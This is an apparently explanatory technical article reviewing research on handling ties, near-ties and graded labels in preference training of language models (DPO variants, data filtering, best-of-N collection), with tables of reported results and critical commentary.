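The tie-aware methods showed almost no sign of a benefit on French–English translation. The best BLEURT scores were between 76.4 and 76.6 for all four methods, and plain DPO on clear pairs reached 76.5 at a divergence of 10.7, about as close to the reference model as the tie-aware methods got. As β rose from 0.5 to 1.2, DPO-RK's translations grew from 1.20 to 1.57 times the length of the reference translations, and its score on COMET, a second metric, fell from 85.7 to 84.8, below the starting model's 85.4. This is the kind of metric exploitation that Chen and colleagues say ties help to prevent.

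### Can the trained model recognise a tie?

They also tested whether the models could tell ties from clear preferences, using 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of translations that the models hadn't seen. A pair counted as a predicted tie if "tie" was the most probable outcome, which means a margin within 0.85 of zero for DPO-RK and within 1.39 for DPO-D. Calling every pair a tie would score 50%.

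| Training (β = 0.1) | Rao-Kupper rule: overall (clear, tied) | Davidson rule: overall (clear, tied) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% (87.1%, 33.1%) | 65.3% (84.4%, 46.3%) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% (72.0%, 62.1%) | 71.0% (59.1%, 82.8%) |
| The matching tie-aware loss | 73.1% (74.5%, 71.7%) | 73.8% (79.6%, 67.9%) |

The tie-aware losses scored about 73%, against 60–71% for plain DPO. Their accuracy fell at larger β, to 58.5% for DPO-RK and 62.7% for DPO-D at β = 1. These thresholds are fixed, which lowers the score of a model whose margins are all on a larger scale. But a better threshold probably wouldn't help plain DPO trained on clear pairs much, because its margins had a standard deviation of 13.2 on tied pairs and 12.0 on clear pairs. It favoured one response in a tied pair about as strongly as in a clear pair. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation on tied pairs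 was 1.3.

This looks much better than the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose Bradley-Terry reward models did not give smaller margins where people disagreed, but the tasks are not equally hard. Chen and colleagues' ties come from automatic scores rather than people, and each test pair was either the closest or the furthest apart of 32 translations. The model may have learned what BLEURT treats as equal, including its mistakes. The summary ties depend on a model's own margins, which is even more circular. To check those ties, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair. Plain DPO's win rate hardly changed, going from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original labels on these pairs carried little information.

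At NeurIPS, Chen and colleagues reported improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning, and the slides for their talk describe two further ways of making ties. For translation, they counted a pair as tied if metrics disagreed about which was better. For school mathematics, they took two solutions at random as a tied pair whenever all eight of the model's attempts were correct. The second method is attractive because anyone can check that both answers are right. But disagreement between metrics may mean that the two translations are good in different ways. A tie loss would then keep their relative odds at the reference model's value, although nobody judged them equal.

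### TODO

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss as DPO-RK with a smaller threshold, α = 0.5. At this setting, equally good responses tie only 24% of the time, and a tie is never the most probable outcome. The paper treats two UltraFeedback responses as tied if GPT-4 gave them the same overall score. In one such pair, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but the original dataset marks one as chosen.

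They trained two models on 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties and had GPT-4 score the answers to MT-Bench questions out of ten:

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B: DPO | Mistral-7B: TODO | Llama 3 8B: DPO | Llama 3 8B: TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beats DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, although the paper says it wins all of them. Ties are not the main reason, since with Mistral-7B, TODO does best without ties and gets worse each time more are added. Without ties, the two losses differ only in TODO's threshold, which makes it push the rewards of the two responses in every pair apart more strongly. Some of the improvement Chen and colleagues found with DPO-RK may also come from its threshold, because they didn't train DPO-RK or DPO-D on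 clear pairs alone.

Mistral-7B averaged 66.2% on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after DPO on data without ties, and 70.6% after DPO on data with 10% ties. After TODO, it averaged about 71% with either dataset. DPO's increase of more than four points from a small change in the data suggests that single training runs are unreliable for this comparison.

Guo and colleagues also trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, in the only experiment described here where people supplied the ties. When ties went from none to 17% of the training data, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, and TODO's rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. The best result with ties was one point above the best result without them, which is about one standard error if the test set had 1,500 pairs, as it did for UltraFeedback.

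### Grades of preference

Annotation forms often ask whether one response is slightly or much better than another. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) turns each grade into a number between 0 and 1 and trains on it as a soft label. This requires the numbers, averaged over the population of annotators, to equal the preference probability.

Labels that record ties and degrees of preference can give much more precise estimates than one-bit labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. If each label is 1 for A and 0 for B, the labels have a variance of 0.24. If instead 40% of annotators answer "slightly better", coded as 0.75, and the rest call a tie, coded as 0.5, the average is still 0.6 but the variance is 0.015, so a sixteenth as many labels would give the same precision. The difficulty is choosing the codes. If "slightly better" should count as 0.6, coding it as 0.75 exaggerates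 every such preference, and collecting more labels won't correct that.

Developers can use a soft label q in several ways. The obvious one is the weighted loss that DPO-PRO starts from, which has a finite target margin. Furuta and colleagues (2024) propose another in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. They replace the probability of the chosen response with a geometric average of both responses' probabilities, with weights q and 1 − q, and do the reverse for the rejected one. Taking logarithms, this multiplies the margin by 2q − 1, so the loss becomes

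−log σ((2q − 1)m).

At q = 0.5, the loss is constant, so the pair has no effect. At any q above 0.5, the target is still infinite, but the push towards it is weak when q is near 0.5.

A third option, DPO with an offset (ODPO), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, uses the loss −log σ(m − δ), where the offset δ grows with the score gap between the responses. DPO-RK on clear pairs is the special case in which δ is the same for every pair. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the margin up on a pair with q = 0.6, using an offset of 0.41, the gap that corresponds to 60%. A negative number means the method pushes the margin down.

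| Current margin | DPO, one-bit label | Soft label | Geometric average | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Only the soft label ever lowers the margin. Lowering it is right if q is an accurate preference probability that the model should reproduce. The geometric average is more suitable if q only measures how much to trust the label. Furuta and colleagues report their largest gains where most labels had only moderate confidence.

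An offset doesn't protect against near-ties. It treats a pair with a tiny score gap as plain DPO does and pushes harder on pairs with larger gaps, so a large scoring error does more damage. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback without ties, ODPO barely outperformed DPO, with an accuracy of 76.8% against 76.4% and an MT-Bench score of 5.95 against 5.94.

Annotators' behaviour can also indicate how strong a preference is. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better, so a slow choice suggests a near-tie. *ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, uses this idea to train reward models. Response times also depend on the length of the text and the annotator's habits, so the method compares times only within groups of similar comparisons. It then trains the reward model to give larger margins to the comparisons that rank as stronger in their group, without assuming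 that half the time means twice the preference. However, the response times in its experiments were simulated, and its language-model experiments measured strength by agreement between annotators. It is still unclear whether real response times are informative enough for long chatbot answers.

### When one bit is better

More detailed labels do not always give a better ranking. In July 2025, Xu, Zhang and Wang proved in *When Less Is More* that reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses can make the error in a recovered ranking fall faster as data accumulate. Their result applies to comparisons without ties and to a counting algorithm, which ranks items by the sum of their results.

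A simple case shows why this can happen. Suppose the better response wins 60% of comparisons, and annotators say "much better" half the time, whichever response they choose. If a slight win counts as 1 point and a big win as 2, the grades add variation without adding information. Adding up points then takes about 12% more comparisons than counting wins to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

The result reverses if the grades are informative. Suppose annotators say "much better" in 70% of cases where they pick the better response and 30% where they pick the worse one. Counting points then needs only about 40% as many comparisons as counting wins. Real grades seem to carry some information of this kind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones.

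The theorem is about counting. It doesn't show that one-bit labels contain more information than graded labels, which is impossible because anyone with graded labels can discard the grades. A method that learned how reliable each grade is could give uninformative grades no extra weight. Ranking error also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, which is the main information grades are supposed to provide.

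### Training on a partial ranking

An annotator who reads three answers may say only that A is the best. Rank-breaking turns this into two pairs, A over B and A over C. If all three answers have equal scores, each pair has probability 1/2, and treating the pairs as independent gives A a 1/4 chance of being best. The actual chance is 1/3, which is higher because both comparisons involve A and are therefore positively correlated.

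The Plackett-Luce model gives the correct probability for a single best choice,

P(A is best) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))).

Given enough rankings that follow this model, both approaches estimate the same scores, but they give one judgement different weights. When the scores are equal, the two pairs push A's score up with a total weight of 1, compared with 2/3 for the single event. With eight responses, the weights are 3.5 and 0.875, so splitting one judgement into seven pairs quadruples its influence at the start of training. If a dataset has lists of different lengths, splitting would give the prompts with long lists far more weight than the evidence justifies.

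The same reasoning covers other partial rankings. The probability of a partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it. With equal scores:

| What the annotator reported | Probability as one event | Product of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, and C beats D | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A beats B and C | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A beats B, and B beats C | 1/6 | 1/8 (all three pairs) |
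| A and B both beat C and D | 1/6 | 1/16 |

The probabilities of pairs that share no response, as in the first row, can be multiplied safely. The sum becomes impractical for long lists with a complicated pattern of gaps, since ten responses have 3.6 million complete rankings. Choosing the best response or ranking the top few doesn't require this sum, because the formula is a short product. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses such likelihoods to train language models on single-best and top-k choices, and reports better alignment than methods restricted to pairs.

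In a partial ranking, an unranked pair also differs from a tie. In the vaccine example, the two criteria left the precise answer A and the plain answer C unranked. A tie label on A and C would pull their margin to zero. The partial ranking has no term for that pair, so other data can determine which answer ranks higher.

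## Whether to discard near-tied pairs

Tie-aware losses need data in which someone has marked the ties, and most datasets record only winners. A simpler remedy is to drop the pairs with a small score gap before training. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Judges mislabel near-ties more often than clear pairs.
2. A near-tie teaches the model little about which responses are better.
3. Near-ties destabilise training.
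4. Clear pairs are plentiful, so losing the near-ties costs little.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response better or significantly better than the rejected one, and discarded pairs of similar responses. Current practice is harder to establish because, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, most developers of leading models don't disclose their preference pairs.

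### How many wrong labels a filter removes

Judges do mislabel near-ties more often if the errors in their scores are random. But a filter can only use the recorded score gaps, which contain the same errors. Suppose a judge's scores have an error of 0.6, and half of the recorded gaps are below 1, as in UltraFeedback. If true gaps and errors both follow normal distributions, filtering has these effects:

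| Pairs kept | Share of data kept | Wrong labels among kept pairs | Wrong labels among dropped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% | – |
| Score gap of at least 0.5 | 73% | 12% | 41% |
| Score gap of at least 1 | 50% | 6% | 33% |

Most of the dropped labels are right. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so we can estimate how many clean labels each version of the dataset is equivalent to. As a share of the full dataset's size, the estimate is 37% for the full dataset, 43% for the lightly filtered one and 38% for the half-sized one. Light filtering therefore helps a little, and dropping half the data makes almost no difference. The estimate overstates the benefit of filtering, because it counts an error on a near-tie as being as harmful as any other error.

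Filtering by score gap doesn't remove systematic errors. If a judge favors longer answers, the long, wrong answer about rice scores much higher than the short, correct one, and the filter keeps the pair. If such errors make up 6% of a dataset and the filter drops half the data but none of these pairs, their share rises to 12%.

### An audit by reward model

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five public DPO datasets against FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed with the labels more often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features make the worse program easier to spot. In HelpSteer, reward differences clustered around zero, which suggests many near-ties.

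FsfairX makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels doesn't mean that 20–30% of them are wrong. If the labels err at rate e and FsfairX errs independently at rate f, they disagree on a share e(1 − f) + f(1 − e) of pairs. A disagreement of 25% then implies that 25% of labels are wrong if FsfairX is perfect, 19% if it errs on a tenth of pairs, and 8% if it errs on a fifth. Shared biases can make the true error rate higher than these estimates, because FsfairX will agree with a wrong label if it makes the same mistake as the labeller. Its developers trained it on a mixture of preference datasets, so it probably has some of the usual biases. Djuhera and colleagues report similar results with a second reward model, but that model could have the same biases.

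Training models on the filtered data is a better test. The researchers combined the five datasets and kept pairs that had a well-written prompt, a chosen response with a fairly high reward, and a label that FsfairX agreed with. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Training on these pairs instead of TuluDPO raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 53.96 to 54.16 for a Llama 3.1 8B model and from 59.56 to 60.48 for a Qwen2.5 7B model. It also made both models worse at coding and at following precise instructions.

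The researchers then put back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and 3,000 pairs on general questions and reasoning whose prompts were only of average quality. This raised the average by 1.88 points to 56.04 for Llama and by 1.57 points to 62.05 for Qwen, while the original filtering had added 0.20 and 0.92 points. Some of the gain over TuluDPO may also come from combining five sources.

These results are evidence against the premise that clear pairs are plentiful. A dataset can have plenty of them overall but too few for a particular skill. The experiment is weaker evidence about near-ties, because the filter depended on which response FsfairX scored higher, not on how much higher.

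### What a close pair can teach

Whether near-ties are informative depends on what the model needs to learn. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the size of the gap between two responses' scores (its Fisher information) is p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability. This is 0.25 for an exact tie, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. Labels on near-ties are therefore the most useful for estimating the size of a gap but the least useful for finding which response is better, since the number of labels needed for that grows with the inverse square of the gap.

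To test the effect of near-ties, Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three subsets by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The model trained on the largest gaps did best on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on the smallest gaps did worst. With small gaps, the training loss also fell more slowly and the model learned smaller margins.

This shows that 5,000 near-ties are less useful than 5,000 clear pairs, but not that a developer who already has the clear pairs would do better without the near-ties.

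A more extreme experiment used 2,000 training pairs whose two responses had identical scores, so the choice of winner was arbitrary. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good responses and to 3.3% with bad ones. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and they don't show that arbitrary labels are reliably harmful.

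### Whether near-ties destabilise training

Likelihood displacement, the usual explanation for the instability, depends on how similarly the model represents two responses, not on how close they are in quality. Pang and colleagues compared the score gaps between paired responses in UltraFeedback with the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning). Responses with closer scores tended to have embeddings that were further apart. The researchers found this counterintuitive and suspected a problem with the embedding model, but two good answers to an open question may also take different approaches.

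They also tried several existing remedies for displacement on Llama 3 8B:

| Training on UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs that CHES selects | 8.1% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs that CHES selects | 6.2% |
| Cal-DPO, a modified loss | 4.6% |
| DPOP, which penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability | 4.5% |
| DPO plus a term that rewards the chosen response's probability | 4.3% |

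None of the remedies beat plain DPO. Either displacement did little harm here or the remedies' drawbacks outweighed their benefits. Either way, displacement is a poor reason to discard near-ties from a general chat dataset. The case for discarding pairs of similar refusals is stronger.

### Imitating the chosen response

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which keeps the near-ties but trains on them differently. It sorts the pairs by score gap and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest. It then takes the remaining 7,387 pairs and trains the model to imitate the chosen response, using the loss

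−(1/T) · log π(chosen response),

where T is the response's length in tokens. The rejected response plays no part in this second stage.

Imitation is less sensitive than DPO to wrong labels on near-ties. With a flipped label, DPO makes the better response less likely relative to the worse one, while imitation trains the model on a response that is almost as good. Imitating either response works only if both are good, and a small score gap doesn't guarantee that.

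The table compares MixDPO with DPO and with SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method that discards difficult pairs. SelectiveDPO measures difficulty by the DPO loss on pairs held out from training, rather than by the score gap.

| Model and test | Starting model | DPO | SelectiveDPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 3.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 10.2% | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
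| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.9% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 2.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.2% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 3.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

With Llama, MixDPO does worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe it as consistently better. They also credit the imitation stage with curbing overlong responses, but long responses probably still raise Llama's win rate a good deal, since its raw win rate is more than twice its length-controlled one.

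In an ablation that isolates the treatment of near-ties, adding the imitation stage after identical DPO training on the clear pairs notably raised the length-controlled win rate and lowered the raw win rate only slightly. This is the most direct evidence that the discarded pairs contain something useful.

However, the method is sensitive to the cutoff. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, which is worse than plain DPO. At 1.5, about half of the pairs were used for imitation and the win rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before training. In another test, the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of pairs with the next hardest, so that the model imitated the wrong tenth, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. Noise in the score gaps will put many pairs in a real dataset on the wrong side of any cutoff, so a developer can't count on a gain like the one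 at 0.5.

### A small model margin is a different thing

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) give what looks like the opposite advice. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they keep only the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins and often match or beat training on the full dataset. But they select by model margin, which can differ widely from the score gap:

| Pair, with the chosen response first | Score gap | Model margin |
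|---|---|---|
| Two good explanations of the blue sky in similar styles | Small | Small |
| Two equally good explanations, the first in a style the model favours | Small | Large |
| "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112", for a model that is weak at arithmetic | Large | Small |
| A short, correct answer about rice and a long, wrong one, for a model that favours length | Large | Negative |

The two measures are correlated in UltraFeedback, but one can't replace the other. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, DPO's margins varied as much on tied pairs as on clear ones.

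Qi and colleagues take their margins from a separate model that has already had preference training. They rank pairs by signed margin, starting with those whose labels the model contradicts most strongly. If the model contradicts more than a tenth of the labels, as FsfairX did in four datasets, it contradicts the label of every selected pair.

This undermines their theoretical argument. They point out that DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins but set aside negative margins as undesirable, although their method selects those first. DPO's weights also depend on the margins of the model being trained, which all start at zero. Their second argument is that a margin of zero means maximum uncertainty and therefore maximum information. That is true if the model is uncertain because it has something to learn, but if judges split evenly, no amount of training will remove the uncertainty.

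The empirical results are more persuasive. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO training of a Llama 3.1 8B model:

| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Tenth with lowest margins | Tenth chosen by SelectiveDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
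| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

Training on the lowest-margin tenth of pairs scores about one point higher than training on a random tenth on every dataset. A random tenth scores at most 1.5 points below the full dataset, which means much of the data is redundant for this test. This supports the premise that a developer can do without some pairs, but it applies to clear pairs as much as to near-ties. Selecting easy pairs with SelectiveDPO never did better than selecting at random.

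Reward models benefited less. In three of the four cases, the full dataset gave better overall accuracy on RewardBench than the lowest-margin tenth. On Skywork, training on the selected tenth raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered it on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. The gain on difficult chat comparisons suggests that contradicted labels can help partly because some of them correct a superficial preference, such as one for longer responses. Others are presumably wrong. On SHP, keeping only the lowest 5% gave an overall accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. Wrong labels may be more concentrated among the pairs with the lowest margins, although the smaller sample could also explain the drop.

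### The value of a pair depends on the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied diverging preferences) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that no pair is good or bad in itself. They estimate a pair's influence by comparing its gradient with the average gradient over a validation set. The more closely the two point in the same direction, the more a small training step on the pair should reduce the validation loss.

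One study computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, split the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. Training on the low-influence third worsened performance on unseen pairs. With the high-influence third, the average margin on unseen pairs kept growing, but the loss eventually rose because the model widened a few margins while narrowing many others. Only the middle third steadily improved both the average margin and the loss.

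Computing influence exactly took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with a billion parameters. The paper's practical method, LossDiff-IRM, takes five minutes. It scores each pair on two measures, the model's margin after brief training and the difference between the pair's loss under this model and under a copy trained on the validation set. It keeps pairs in the middle range on both measures, which was 64% of the data for the two models below. The figures are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts.

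| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Filtering by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen, which fits the claim that the value of a pair depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that the pairs selected for two models overlapped more when the models came from the same family. Even the dropped pairs improved both models over their starting points on this test.

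Qi and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. Their evidence is that they selected data using margins from three different models and got similar RewardBench accuracies, between 74.9% and 75.9%. But they trained the same kind of reward model on all three selections. They also didn't report how much the selections overlapped, and different subsets can be equally useful.

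Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest tenth of margins, while Zhang and colleagues discard those with the highest and lowest margins. They may differ partly because their margins come from different sources. If a pair still has a negative margin after the model has trained on the dataset, its label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels. That is a stronger sign of an error than a disagreement with an outside model. Nobody has compared the two rules on the same model and data.

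Influence measures agreement with the validation labels, so if the validation annotators also prefer long, wrong answers, the pairs that teach this preference will look useful. Zhang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the validation labels at random, and the selected data still beat the full dataset in many cases. However, they didn't test errors that the training and validation labels share.

### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

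Adding tied pairs can also help. A preference dataset may lead a model to rely on a feature such as length, either because longer responses win more often or because length correlates with real quality. In an earlier 2026 paper, Christian Moya and colleagues showed that this reliance can persist even with unlimited data from the same source. Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in the irrelevant feature, and labels each response the winner half the time.

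For a pair with margin m, the average DPO loss over the two labels is ½ℓ(m) + ½ℓ(−m), which is lowest at a margin of zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out the gradient for a model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on features of the response, up to normalisation:

gradient of tie loss = (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

Here d lists the differences between the two responses' features. Its entries for relevant features such as accuracy are zero, so training on the tie changes only the weights on irrelevant features. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. Suppose someone pads an answer with 200 needless words and the model prefers the padded version by a margin of 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is then ½ tanh(0.5), or 0.23, so training reduces the weight on length. The slope is 0.45 at a margin of 3 and zero at a margin of zero, where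 the tie leaves the weight unchanged.

Ties are most useful when the model strongly prefers one of the two responses. Moya and colleagues show that, if the feature differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is the model's preference margin. A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about three times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 1. Selecting the ties with the largest absolute margins requires only the log-probabilities that DPO already uses.

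They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating matter, while seven other details, such as the building's age, only correlate with quality in the training data. In the other, the safer of two responses is always better, and in the training data it usually contains more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations. With 500 ties selected by margin, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. On hotels, 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones.

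Moya and colleagues knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. This is harder with real text. For example, removing 200 words from a legal document may also remove an edge case that matters. They leave open how to construct reliable ties for such data.

Training on ties doesn't justify keeping ordinary near-ties with their original labels. If a judge who prefers longer answers picks the padded one in every tie, the model learns from those pairs to prefer length. To keep these pairs without teaching that bias, a developer would have to randomize the labels, include each pair in both directions, or use a tie-aware loss.

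### Choosing pairs at collection

Developers can avoid many near-ties when they build the dataset. In a common method, they sample N responses to a prompt, use the best as the chosen response, and use either the worst or a random one of the rest as the rejected response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse both designs in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, assuming that the judge always identifies the best and worst correctly.

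Their exact results are for a simplified version, in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. Let q be a response's percentile, written as a fraction, among all the responses that the sampling model might produce. When there are many possible responses, each with a small probability, the formulas for the learned reward reduce to

best against random: (N − 1) · log q,

best against worst: (N − 1) · log( q / (1 − q) ),

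plus a constant. Both keep the true order, but they produce very different gaps. With N = 4:

| Responses compared | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th percentiles | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 90th and 50th percentiles | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 99th and 90th percentiles | 0.3 | 7.2 |

Raising N to 16 makes every gap five times as large. In the practical designs, both responses come from the same set of N, and the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins still approach those of the simplified version as N grows, if the rewards are bounded.

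Percentiles measure how a response ranks among the model's other attempts, not how good it is. Suppose the middle 80% of a model's summaries have a quality between 6.9 and 7.1 out of ten. Summaries at the two ends of this range are near-ties, but they are at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so sampling best against worst with N = 4 teaches a gap of 13. A design meant to avoid near-ties can therefore teach the model that some of them are clear wins. With a real judge, the gap would be smaller, because random errors would often change which summary came out best.

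A larger N widens the margins, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the extremes and reduces connectivity, so the data contain less information about responses in the middle. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main expense. They also suggest changing the sampling model so that more of its responses fall between the ones the reward model will later need to tell apart.
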